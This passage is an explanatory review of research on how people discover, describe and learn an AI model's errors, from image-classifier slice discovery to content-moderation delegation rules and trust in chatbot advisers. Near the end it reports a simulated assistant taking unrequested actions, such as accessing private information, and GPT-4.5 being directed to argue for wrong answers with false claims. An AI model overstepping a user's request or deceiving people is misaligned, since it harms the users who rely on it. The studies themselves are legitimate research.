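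Domino fits 25 clusters with expectation maximization, the alternating procedure that the blind-spot method also uses to weigh its labels. It keeps the clusters where predictions differ most from the correct labels.

Finally, Domino describes each slice by averaging its embeddings, subtracting the average for the class, and picking the closest phrase from a long list. For a slice of car images, the subtraction removes what all cars share, so the phrase captures what is distinctive about that slice. A person can also look at the images directly. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* reports that when researchers applied Domino to a classifier's errors on cars, one slice contained photographs taken inside cars and another contained race cars.

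To measure how many slices Domino misses, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 1,235 models with known weaknesses. They altered the training data so that each model would do badly on a chosen group, either by making the group rare, mislabeling some of its images, or creating a misleading correlation like the one between chest drains and collapsed lungs. Domino found 36% of these planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The researchers warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security, since a model may be failing on slices the tool did not find.

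Slice discovery also depends on the labels in the test set. In *VISLIX* (2025), experts explored the slices of a car detector and traced some of its apparent errors to bad labels. One expert said the model had identified a car that the person labelling the image had missed. The fix in such cases is to correct the labels.

Unlike planted slices, slices in ordinary data have no names. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that real error slices have no ground truth, and that different people may describe the same group of data very differently. Researchers still score new methods against known groups. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, measures how uniformly each discovered slice matches a known one. A good score does not show that someone who looks at the slice will reach a correct conclusion about the model.

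### Testing what people conclude

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this by comparing Domino with PlaneSpot, which clusters images using the examined model's own internal representation and its confidence. As a baseline, they filled slices with randomly chosen errors, to imitate a developer who simply browses mistakes.

The model recognized objects in everyday photographs. The researchers chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from each of the two algorithms and four from the baseline, 60 slices in all. The participants were 15 computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing where they came from. Three people saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

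For each object, participants first saw 40 random photographs of it and the model's accuracy on the whole class. Then, for each slice, they saw the 20 most typical images, with red borders around the ones the model got wrong. They described one group on which they thought the model did badly, selected the images that matched the description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. The instructions gave "tennis rackets without people" as an example of a good description and "small tennis rackets" as a bad one, because readers might disagree about what counts as small.

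The researchers scored each hypothesis on a wider set of photographs. They ranked the photographs of the object by similarity to the description, using CLIP, then checked by hand which ones matched, and stopped at 40 matches. A hypothesis counted as correct if

*accuracy on the class − accuracy on the described group > 0.2*

so the model had to do at least 20 percentage points worse on the group than on the object in general. The researchers dropped hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs, which left 136 of the 180. The study therefore offers little evidence about rare groups.

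Of the 136 hypotheses, 70 were correct, or 51%. Two other ways of scoring changed the level but not the order.

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses, main scoring | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Correct when compared with every photograph of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Correct with a stricter search for matching photographs | 48% | 67% | 89% |
| Images that matched the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

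The level changes because CLIP tends to retrieve clear, typical views, which are easy for the model. The model recognized broccoli in 88% of the photographs retrieved for "a photo of broccoli" but in 58% of all broccoli photographs. The main scoring compares one retrieved sample with another to cancel out this bias. If the model were right on 65% of the photographs that matched a description, the main scoring would count the hypothesis as correct because that is 23 points below 88%. The same photographs would look slightly easier than average if compared with the 58% for all broccoli photographs.

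Participants found slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors. But in the main scoring, only Domino's slices had a statistically significant advantage over random errors in producing correct hypotheses. PlaneSpot's slices were as easy to describe as Domino's and matched people's descriptions equally well, but about half of the hypotheses people formed from PlaneSpot's slices were wrong.

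### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Researchers had often judged slices by their coherence, meaning how well a single description fits the images. Johnson and colleagues found almost no relationship between coherence and correctness. Across the slices from the two algorithms, the correlation between the number of matching images and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Where at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the algorithms.

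The algorithms select for errors, so they can make a group of images look like a weakness when the model does no worse on it than usual. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of giraffes, including 80% of giraffes behind fences, and the data contain 200 photographs of the latter, of which it misses 40. An algorithm looking for similar errors could show a person 20 of these photographs, 16 of them misses. Because all 20 show giraffes behind fences, the person may conclude that fences confuse the model, even though its accuracy on a new sample of such photographs would be the usual 80%.

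Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, found cases of this kind when they tested Domino's automatic captions on new photographs. One caption clearly described a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom, but a strong image classifier failed on only 10% of new photographs that fit it. Depending on how Domino generated the captions, 33% or 62% were unusable because they were nonsensical or left out the object in question, as in "a photo of setup by banana". For the remaining captions, the classifier's average failure rate was 7–9%, compared with 1% for plain photographs of the same objects and 11% for the original test images.

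Gao and colleagues' own tool, AdaVision, keeps a person involved throughout. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and the tool retrieves matching photographs from a collection of five billion. The user marks a few of the model's outputs as right or wrong, and the next search favours photographs that resemble the failures. The user can then see how the model performs on new examples and revise the description before settling on it.

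Forty people with graduate-level training tried AdaVision on several models and found nearly twice as many failures as with a version that searched by description alone. One classifier gave the label "microwave" to kitchen countertops and "cauldron" to witches' hats, even in photographs with no microwave or cauldron. On new photographs that fit descriptions found with AdaVision, the same classifier failed 28% of the time, about three times as often as on photographs that fit Domino's captions. The comparison favours AdaVision somewhat, because it used the five descriptions per object with the most failures. But the photographs were new, so the descriptions predicted errors beyond the ones they were based on.

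Domino's slices led to correct hypotheses in 73% of cases in one study, but its captions barely predicted errors in the study by Gao and colleagues. People may describe slices better than the captioning step does. Gao and colleagues also tested much stronger classifiers, which leave fewer errors to cluster, and a few errors can easily look like a pattern by chance.

Some newer methods change what counts as a slice. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* requires the errors in a slice to have the same cause, and groups test images whose predictions were influenced by the same training data. *GH-ESD* (2025) starts from a written hypothesis and scores how strongly each object in the images fits it. The hypothesis passes only if errors become more common as the fit improves. The hypothesis in the giraffe example would fail, because photographs with obvious fences would produce no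 more errors than photographs without fences.

### When people read the same errors differently

Johnson and colleagues also compared the three descriptions that people wrote for each of the 40 slices from the algorithms. All three meant the same thing for only 25% of the slices, and all three were different for 30%. For one slice, everyone identified "broccoli on pizza", while for another, people gave three unrelated ideas about what was wrong.

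The true level of agreement may be lower, because the comparison was lenient. Two annotators judged whether pairs of descriptions were synonymous, and a pair counted as a match if either of them thought so. Of the 120 possible pairs, 48 matched, but both annotators considered only 26 of those synonymous. The distinctions can be fine. For example, the annotators' instructions treat "a photo of children eating broccoli" and "photos of broccoli and small children" as different groups, because a child can sit next to broccoli without eating it.

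Some of this disagreement comes from the slices rather than from differences in how people understood the model. In a pilot study, participants who could write whatever they liked often named two groups, such as giraffes in silhouette and giraffes with a striped animal. The main study asked for one group, so two people who had noticed both could still give different answers. People also differ in how broadly they describe a group. One practitioner who used Deblinder could not decide between "face is obstructed" and the narrower "hair is covering their face".

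The rest reflects what each person notices and expects. The participants had never worked with the model, and 20 images fit many explanations, so their descriptions are closer to first impressions than to settled mental models. Johnson and colleagues note that people bring different prior knowledge to a slice, and that clinicians or content moderators might interpret slices from their own fields differently than computer science students would. A developer who asks only one person therefore gets one plausible interpretation of the errors. Asking several people does not guarantee a correct interpretation, because an unrepresentative sample of images can mislead all of them.

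When people disagree about why a model fails, their disagreement is useful for deciding what to test next. If one person blames children eating broccoli and another blames children near broccoli, testing the model on photographs of children near broccoli but not eating it will distinguish the two explanations. Most tools instead retrieve more images like the ones that suggested the hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also search for counter-evidence, and some of their participants asked to see how the model did on other images that fit their descriptions.

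Someone repairing a model may not need to know which of two overlapping descriptions is right. In *HiBug2*, fixing one error slice also improved accuracy on overlapping slices. The exact description matters more to someone deciding when to rely on the model, because one that is too broad leads them to reject correct answers.

### Failures that users do not report

Slice discovery and the workers who wrote reports for Deblinder both started from a list of errors. Outside such studies, developers depend on users to notice failures and point them out. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated how often chatbot users do this, using 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. The users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations.

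A failure was *visible* if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the chatbot, repeating the request or expressing frustration. It was *invisible* if the user gave no sign of it. *Mixed* conversations contained both kinds. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, sorted the conversations and found failures in 63% of them. Of those, 12% were visible, 79% invisible and 9% mixed. Users therefore reacted to at least one failure in about a fifth of the conversations that went wrong.

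A failure is "invisible" when nothing in the conversation shows that the user noticed it, though they may have. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so they could not have complained about the reply there. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The most common type was the *walkaway*, Potts and Sudhof's term for when the user stops without getting what they needed. Some of these people probably noticed the problem and left because of it. Two other common types suggest that the user did not notice. In the *confidence trap*, the chatbot states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. In the *silent mismatch*, it gives a plausible answer to a question the user did not ask.

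These figures also depend on the AI model's judgment. A second model, GPT-5.4, agreed with it in 94% of cases, but both worked from the same summary of each conversation, which listed signals such as factual errors and user corrections. When they read the conversations directly, agreement fell to 86%. Corrected for chance, agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two models can make the same mistakes, so even high agreement does not show that the failure count is right.

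The share of failures that users reacted to varied by subject. Among the ten most common subjects, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where code that doesn't run is hard to overlook and many users are experts. Silent mismatches were most strongly associated with creative writing. A map of errors based on complaints would therefore exaggerate the chatbot's problems with code relative to those with stories. Users who accept a wrong answer leave evidence only in what they do next, which is one reason some researchers look for error regions in records of people's reliance on AI instead.

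Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the requests from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible. The test is evidence that chatbots have improved, but it cannot show whether users have become better or worse at noticing chatbots' failures, because the people who wrote the requests never saw the new answers.

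## Rules written by people for when to trust a moderation model

Failure reports and slices describe where a model goes wrong. People can also write down in advance where they think a model is reliable enough to act alone. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, call this *conditional delegation*. People write rules that define which cases the model handles without supervision, and the remaining cases go elsewhere, for example to human reviewers or another model. An algorithm can also learn such rules from records of past decisions, but rules written by people show part of where they think the model errs.

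The researchers tested the idea on content moderation, which means finding and removing comments that break a website's rules. Volunteer moderators on a large forum cannot weigh a model's advice on every comment, as a judge can on every case. Many Reddit moderators therefore write rules for AutoModerator, a program that can report or delete all comments containing certain words. These rules also catch harmless comments, because people often swear without attacking anyone.

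### How a delegation rule works

In the experiment, each rule is a keyword. If a comment contains the keyword and the model predicts that the comment is toxic, the system reports it. Comments that match no rule get no action, as with AutoModerator.

| Approach | The system reports a comment if |
|---|---|
| Model alone | The model predicts that it is toxic |
| Manual rules | It contains a listed word |
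| Conditional delegation | It contains a listed word and the model predicts that it is toxic |

Because conditional delegation requires both conditions, it can only remove false alarms, not catch toxic comments that the model misses. Moderators who adopt it hope to gain *precision*, the share of reported comments that are toxic, and accept lower *coverage*, here the number of comments the rules let the system report. (Stringham and colleagues use "coverage" for a region's share of all errors.) Lai and colleagues put precision first because false alarms waste moderators' time. When they tried a version of their model on a Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments.

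Suppose a moderator is considering two rules, one for a rare slur and one for the word "you", and no reported comment contains both.

| Rule | Reported | Toxic | Harmless | Precision | Toxic minus harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare slur | 100 | 95 | 5 | 95% | 90 |
| "You" | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% | 600 |
| Both rules | 1,100 | 895 | 205 | 81% | 690 |

The narrow rule is nearly always right, but the broad one catches more than eight times as many toxic comments. Which is better depends on how much a false alarm costs. If it costs *c* times as much as a correct report is worth, the slur rule is worth 95 − 5*c* and the "you" rule 800 − 200*c*. The broad rule is better as long as *c* is below about 3.6, and above 4 it does more harm than good. In general, a rule with precision *p* is worth having if

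*p > c / (1 + c)*

A forum that sends reports to human reviewers can therefore accept less precise rules than one that deletes comments automatically.

Lai and colleagues measured precision in two ways. *Average precision* is the mean of the rules' individual precisions, 87.5% in the example. *Union precision* is the precision across all comments reported under any rule, 81% in the example. It counts each comment once, so broad rules weigh more. They also calculated a *reward*, the number of toxic comments reported minus the number of harmless ones reported. This treats *c* as 1.

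### Writing and testing the rules

The researchers trained their model on 70,000 Wikipedia comments. One part selects the words that suggest an attack, and another judges the comment from those words alone. Some participants wrote rules for 23,000 other Wikipedia comments, which resembled the training data, and others for 22,000 Reddit comments, which did not. The model's F1 score was about 0.8 on Wikipedia and 0.6 on Reddit, but participants did not see these figures.

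The researchers recruited 240 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 30 for each combination of dataset and condition, and excluded six who did poorly on practice questions. There were four conditions:

- **Manual rules:** participants could search and read comments but saw nothing from the model, and their rules applied to every comment with the keyword.
- **Predictions:** participants also saw whether the model considered each comment toxic.
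- **Predictions and highlights:** in comments that the model considered toxic, the interface also highlighted the words behind the prediction.
- **Predictions, highlights and word list:** participants also saw the 15 words that the model relied on most often in that dataset.

To test a possible rule, participants typed a word into a search bar and read comments that contained it. Those who saw the model's predictions could filter for comments it labeled toxic and judge whether they agreed. The interface showed how many comments matched and how many of those the model labeled toxic, but not how many were actually toxic. So participants could see how broad a rule was, but had to estimate its precision from the comments they read.

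Everyone had to submit at least ten rules. They earned a bonus of 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments that their rules reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones, with a maximum of $2.

### Precision, coverage and effort

On both datasets, participants' delegation rules led to higher precision than the model alone. On Wikipedia, they also did better than manual rules in average precision, union precision and reward. The manual rules were lists of keywords, so this result doesn't show how delegation rules compare with a person reading every comment.

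Delegation rules had no such advantage over manual rules on Reddit. Average precision was about the same in all four conditions, and participants who saw the word list had lower union precision and reward than those who wrote manual rules. The model was weak, which limited how much better rules could help. Raising its confidence threshold wouldn't have solved the problem either. Even when the system reported only comments that the model rated at least 93% likely to be toxic, 58% of them were toxic.

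The study measured coverage only through the reward, which combines it with precision. On Reddit, the reward depended heavily on whether participants thought of two insults, one for women and one for people with intellectual disabilities. Both words were common in the dataset and nearly always toxic, so reporting every comment that contained them earned at least as much as consulting the model.

Participants who saw predictions searched and filtered more than those who wrote manual rules. Explanations saved some of this effort, since people with the word list wrote more rules per minute than people with predictions only. They also submitted more rules on average (12.3) than people in the manual condition (10.6). But neither the highlights nor the list significantly improved precision on either dataset.

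### What the rules show about people's beliefs

Participants who wrote manual rules could rely only on their own view of toxicity. Their ten most common words were almost all slurs and insults, and eight of the ten were the same for Wikipedia and Reddit. Seeing the model's predictions changed the most common words surprisingly little. Among participants who saw only the predictions, the top ten included seven of the manual group's ten on Wikipedia and eight on Reddit.

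The word "fuck" is an exception. More people chose it when they could delegate to the model.

| Share of participants who chose "fuck" | Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Manual rules | 37% | 30% or less |
| Predictions | 62% | 59% |
| Predictions and highlights | 61% | 55% |
| Predictions, highlights and word list | 70% | 59% |

This rule was a good choice on Wikipedia, because the model was usually right when it labeled a comment containing the word as toxic. The rule was less precise on Reddit, where people also use the word casually, but nearly as many participants chose it. They may have recognized that the model could tell some harmless swearing from attacks, but not noticed that it did this less well on Reddit.

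The bonus complicates this interpretation because, with *c* = 1, any rule with a precision above 50% increased a participant's pay, up to the maximum. Someone could therefore choose "fuck" for Reddit while expecting many false alarms. A rule shows only that its author thought the model was good enough for the purpose, not that they thought it was nearly always right.

Participants also overlooked regions where the model was useful. "You" was among the most rewarding words chosen for Wikipedia, because the model was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word. "Her" was among the most rewarding for Reddit, but neither word was among the ten most common choices in any condition. Most people seem to have looked for words that are offensive in themselves rather than words on which the model's predictions are reliable.

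The word list changed choices more directly. On Wikipedia, 87% of the people who saw it chose one slur on the list, compared with 45% of those who saw only predictions. "Asshole" was not on the list, and the share of people who chose it fell from 62% to 47%. But the list contained the words that the model used most often, not those on which it was most often right. On Reddit, only six of the 15 words made better rules than trusting the model everywhere. Lai and colleagues suspect that participants took words from the list without checking them carefully, which would explain why the group that saw the list did worst on Reddit.

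On a five-point scale, people rated their confidence in their own rules at 3.7 and in the model at 3.6. These ratings did not differ significantly between Wikipedia and Reddit, despite the difference between the datasets.

Each participant wrote rules for one dataset, and nobody applied rules from Wikipedia to Reddit. The experiment therefore tests how well people write rules for unfamiliar comments after browsing them, not how well existing rules work when the data changes. The example of "fuck" suggests that some rules would become less precise. The datasets also differ in ways other than their similarity to the training data. For instance, the workers may have known Reddit's conversational style better than Wikipedia's. Moderators with years of experience on a forum might also write better rules than workers who spent about ten minutes on the task.

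### Delegating to language models

The 2022 model is now mainly of historical interest. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) describes how platforms are replacing human moderators with automated systems, including large language models. These models can also apply rules that can't be reduced to keywords. For example, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a system that finds speculative answers in a history forum using the forum's written guidelines.

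Reddit's Rules Hub, which the company announced more widely in August 2026, resembles conditional delegation. Horne (2026) reports in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that moderators write rules in ordinary language, and a language model judges whether a post violates the intent of those rules. For each rule, moderators decide whether the system should remove violating posts automatically or send them to a person. They can test a rule on older posts first and later read logs of what the system did. Reddit tested the tool with moderators from more than 700 communities but says it is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

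A rule that works on old posts may fail on new ones, just as a rule written for Wikipedia may fail on Reddit. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that language models interpret posts through past language, while the meaning of a post depends on its time, context and intention. For example, a rule may stop working when a community adopts new slang, so moderators need to keep checking it.

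People also write rules for AI agents that act on their behalf, but they often delegate very little. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people without software backgrounds set rules for a simulated assistant. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Of their 140 rules, only 10 were "allow", while 114 were "ask", which leaves every decision to the user.

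The assistant then worked through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The people with rules blocked about 40% of these seven, compared with 60% in a group that approved or rejected every action individually. Most of the unrequested actions went ahead because people approved them when asked, not because a rule allowed them. The rules reduced the number of questions from 18 to about 11 per person, but did not reliably reduce total time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

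Broad categories may explain some of the reluctance to choose "allow" or "never". Three of the four categories contained both requested and unrequested actions, so either choice would have caused some mistakes. But every attempt to access private information was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked all of these attempts without blocking any requested ones. In that category, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They set their rules before seeing what the assistant would do, so they could not know that all the attempts would be unrequested. Yan suggests showing users examples of the actions that an "ask" rule would send back to them before they choose it. Participants in the 2022 experiment could see similar examples when they searched for comments before adding a rule.

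## How people learn a model's errors by trial and error

Most users of an AI system learn where it fails by relying on it and seeing what happens, since they cannot look through examples beforehand. Bansal and colleagues studied this with a game in which players earn money by finding out when an AI assistant is wrong.

### The Marvin game

Objects pass along an assembly line on the screen, and the player decides whether each one is defective. An assistant called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. The correct answers are random, so players can't learn to recognize defective objects, only which objects Marvin gets wrong, using features such as shape, colour and size.

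| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

If Marvin is right about a certain kind of object with probability *p*, accepting earns on average

*4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents*

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.8. If Marvin is right 80% of the time overall, a player who accepts everything earns nothing on average, as does one who computes everything. But if all the errors fall in one fifth of the objects, a player who computes those and accepts the rest earns 3.2 cents per object.

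Because of how the payments work, a player who underestimates the size of the error region will tend to find out sooner than one who overestimates it. A player who accepts a wrong answer loses 16 cents at once. A player who computes gets nothing whether Marvin was right or wrong, so the score doesn't show when computing was unnecessary.

### Three properties that affect learning

*Parsimony* describes how simple the error boundary is. In the game, rules define the boundary. A rule such as "red and square" is one combination of two conditions. The hospital software fails on two groups of patients, each defined by age and blood pressure, so its error boundary consists of two such combinations and is less parsimonious.

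*Stochasticity* describes how poorly the rule separates errors from successes. If the software always fails on young patients with low blood pressure and never on anyone else, its error boundary is not stochastic. If it gets 10% of those patients right, the boundary is more stochastic, and a doctor who knows the rule will sometimes override a correct prediction. Errors can look random because the person cannot see a feature that matters, the model was kept simple and doesn't fit some unusual cases, or the outcome is hard to predict.

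*Task dimensionality* is the number of features that describe each input. More features mean more possible rules. Three features with two values each give 12 possible rules with two conditions, such as "small and red", and ten such features give 180.

### What players learned

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each condition and paid them about $20 an hour on average. They dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who had not made an effort, which left about 19 workers per condition. This probably also excluded some people who tried and failed, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

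Some features are easier to notice than others, so workers in the same condition got different but equivalent rules. One worker might have to discover that Marvin failed on red squares, and another that it failed on blue circles.

On average, workers came closer to perfect play as the game went on. The record of one worker shows how uneven this progress can be. Marvin failed on all small circles, and the worker could see three features of each object:

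1. The worker accepted a wrong answer about a small red circle, lost 16 cents, and began to compute for small red circles.
2. The worker kept accepting Marvin's answers about small blue circles, and lost money several times before learning to compute for those too.
3. The worker then accepted a wrong answer about a small red circle again.
4. After that mistake, the worker computed for small circles of either colour and played perfectly.

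Most of this worker's wrong decisions came before round 45. The early belief, "small red circles", was *over-fitted* because it included a colour that happened to be present but did not matter. A worker who computed for all small objects would have made the opposite mistake and *over-generalized*.

Workers earned more when one combination of conditions described all the errors than when two did. They earned less as the number of visible features rose. But for a given number of features, they did better when a single combination contained more conditions. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. A longer description is harder to find, but it covers fewer objects, so workers may lose less by not knowing it.

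### When errors fall on both sides

The researchers also varied how reliably the rule predicted errors. The last two columns below follow from the payments.

| Errors inside the region | Errors outside the region | Average from accepting inside | Average from accepting outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
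| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In the first three conditions, the share of workers who chose the better action rose towards 100% over the game, although noisier errors made the rule harder to learn. In the last condition, the share stayed close to 50%.

Every error is a clue to the rule if all errors fall inside the region, but errors outside it are misleading. Suppose a fifth of the objects belong to the region. In 100 objects, Marvin will make about 17 errors inside it and 12 outside. About four in ten errors will therefore be misleading, and a worker who looks for a rule that explains every error will not find one.

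Weak incentives may also have contributed. Outside the region, accepting earned only 1 cent on average and carried a 15% risk of losing 16 cents. A cautious worker who knew the region exactly could still prefer to compute everywhere, but the researchers would score that choice as wrong for every object outside the region. Workers also had less reason to look for the rule, because perfect play would earn about 0.8 cents per object, compared with 3.2 cents when the errors were clean.

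Accepting inside the region lost 13 cents on average, so incentives can't explain why anyone would knowingly do it. To separate the effects of incentives and confusion, researchers could keep the same error rates but lower the penalty from 16 cents to 4. Accepting would then earn 2.8 cents on average outside the region and lose 2.8 cents inside it. If workers still chose the better action only half the time, confusion would be the more likely cause.

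Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers choosing between two similarly accurate models should prefer the one whose errors are easier to learn, and that even a slightly less accurate model could sometimes lead to better team decisions. They also suggest giving users a scratchpad that summarizes the errors seen so far, which might help people cope with a more complex error boundary.

### When an update moves the errors

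What a user has learned about a model can become wrong when the developer replaces the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has spent a year using software that predicts readmissions with 95% accuracy, and has learned that its predictions for elderly patients are reliable. The developer then installs a version that has 98% accuracy but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor keeps accepting those predictions and may make worse decisions than before.

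An update is *backward compatible* if the new version is right wherever the old one was. Few updates achieve this fully, so the researchers define a compatibility score:

*C = inputs that both versions get right / inputs that the old version gets right*

A score of 1 means the update adds no new errors, but an update with a high score can still do harm. Suppose the software in the example makes predictions for 1,000 patients, 100 of them elderly. The old version is right about 950 patients, including all the elderly ones. The new version is wrong about 20, all elderly. The score is 930/950, or 98%, yet the software is now wrong about a fifth of the elderly patients, the group for whom the doctor had stopped checking its predictions. If the same 20 errors were spread evenly over all patients, the score would be the same, but they would do less to mislead the doctor about any one group.

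The researchers therefore also define compatibility for a particular user, which only requires an update to preserve correct answers on inputs where that user trusts the AI. New errors on other inputs do no harm, because the user overrides the AI there. Developers with many users rarely know when each one trusts the AI, so in practice they have to use the general score.

To test the effect on people, the researchers changed Marvin halfway through a game of 150 rounds, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, Marvin's errors stayed within the old error region, so if it had failed on all blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue ones. For other workers, the new error region included objects Marvin had previously got right.

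The compatible update improved the workers' scores. With the incompatible update, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to unlearn the old rule and find a new one. Yet even a player who had no beliefs about Marvin and accepted every answer would earn more at 85% accuracy than at 80%, an average of 1 cent per object.

Ordinary retraining can cause the same problem. The researchers trained models to predict whether convicts would reoffend, borrowers would default or patients would die in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always improved the models, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. At a score of 0.40, the new model got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one had got right.

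Developers can reduce this by changing what the model learns to minimize:

*new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on examples that the old model got right*

The *loss* measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct answers, and *λ* sets the extra weight on new errors. With *λ* = 1, a mistake on an example that the old model got right counts twice as much as the same mistake on one it got wrong. In the researchers' tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little drop in accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one, but this makes the new model more likely to repeat old mistakes.

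### Learning errors in a real task

Players of Marvin's game know nothing about the task, and a short rule describes many of Marvin's errors. In Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, people worked on a task they knew, and the model's errors were much less regular. The 58 participants were players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's researchers by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

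Participants first judged 60 videos alone and then 80 with a simulated assistant. They saw the correct answer after each of the first 40 videos with the assistant, but not during the last 40. Half the videos in each stage showed stalled vessels. Each participant worked with one of three versions of the assistant, all of which were right about 75% of the videos.

| Version | Stalled vessels missed (of 20) | Flowing vessels labelled "stalled" (of 20) | Wrong when it says "flowing" | Wrong when it says "stalled" |
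|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 25% | 25% |
| Misses stalls | 9 | 1 | 32% | 8% |
| Reports too many stalls | 1 | 9 | 8% | 32% |

At the end, 72% of users disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of errors the assistant made. Most (62%) thought it made as many errors on stalled vessels as on flowing ones. Of the 33 people who answered this question after using one of the two unbalanced versions, 21 thought the two types of error were equally common, nine correctly named the more common type, and three named the less common type.

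In the unbalanced versions, people could have used the assistant's answer as a warning sign, since one of its two answers was wrong four times as often as the other. But even the less reliable answer was right about two thirds of the time, so this sign was weaker than the rule in Marvin's hardest condition, where the error rates were 15% and 85%. People also had only 40 videos with feedback to notice the difference.

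Participants were nevertheless more accurate with the assistant (73%) than alone (66%). Among the 33 people of middling skill, the version that reported too many stalls helped most. The eight who used it improved from 70% to 80%, though eight people are too few for a precise estimate. Those who used the other versions showed no statistically significant gain.

Inkpen and colleagues attribute the result to the players' existing skills. Working alone, players correctly identified 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. When the assistant wrongly reported a stall, they could often see that the blood was flowing. They rejected 68% of the wrong recommendations from the version that wrongly reported stalls, compared with 48% from the version that missed them. People who can judge a case themselves can therefore reject many individual errors without knowing the pattern behind them.

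Users also rated the assistant more highly once they no longer saw the correct answers. Its average rating rose from 2.5 to 3.3 on a five-point scale, although its accuracy had not changed. Familiarity may partly explain the increase, but people may also come to think an assistant makes fewer mistakes when they no longer see them.

People learn a model's error pattern more easily when it depends on a single number they can see than when it depends on an unknown combination of features. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), an AI displayed its confidence, and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers compared how often the AI was right at each level of confidence with how often participants believed it was. The gap narrowed during the experiment, even when the researchers had distorted or inverted the relationship between confidence and accuracy.

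### Advice from a model that is always wrong

Chatbot users often ask about things they do not know, and may never find out whether the answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested how much learning depends on finding out. In the first three, students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its ten-day size on day 5 or day 9. The students got about half the questions right.

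Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, using false claims if necessary. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" adviser always argued for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" adviser argued for the right answer half the time. In the fifth, every adviser argued against the student's original answer, and the researchers measured how many students switched.

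The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about, and the adviser was right about half the time. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. Here the fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so switching answers was always a mistake. Some of these students saw a one-line hint with the recommended answer instead of having a conversation.

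| Share who switched on the fifth question | Feedback, helpful adviser | Feedback, unhelpful adviser | No feedback, helpful adviser | No feedback, unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments 1 and 2, conversation | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| Experiment 3, hint | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

When students received feedback, they relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong four times, but without feedback, an adviser's record made no reliable difference to how much they relied on it. The gap between 48% and 38% in Experiment 3 was not statistically significant, so it does not show that people trusted the unhelpful adviser more.

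Some students still followed bad advisers after feedback. In Experiment 1, 61% switched after four wrong answers in a row, compared with the roughly 40% the researchers estimated would have switched by chance, given how unsure the students were. The adviser was right about half the time on this question, so switching was not always a mistake. In Experiment 3, where switching was always wrong, 21% switched.

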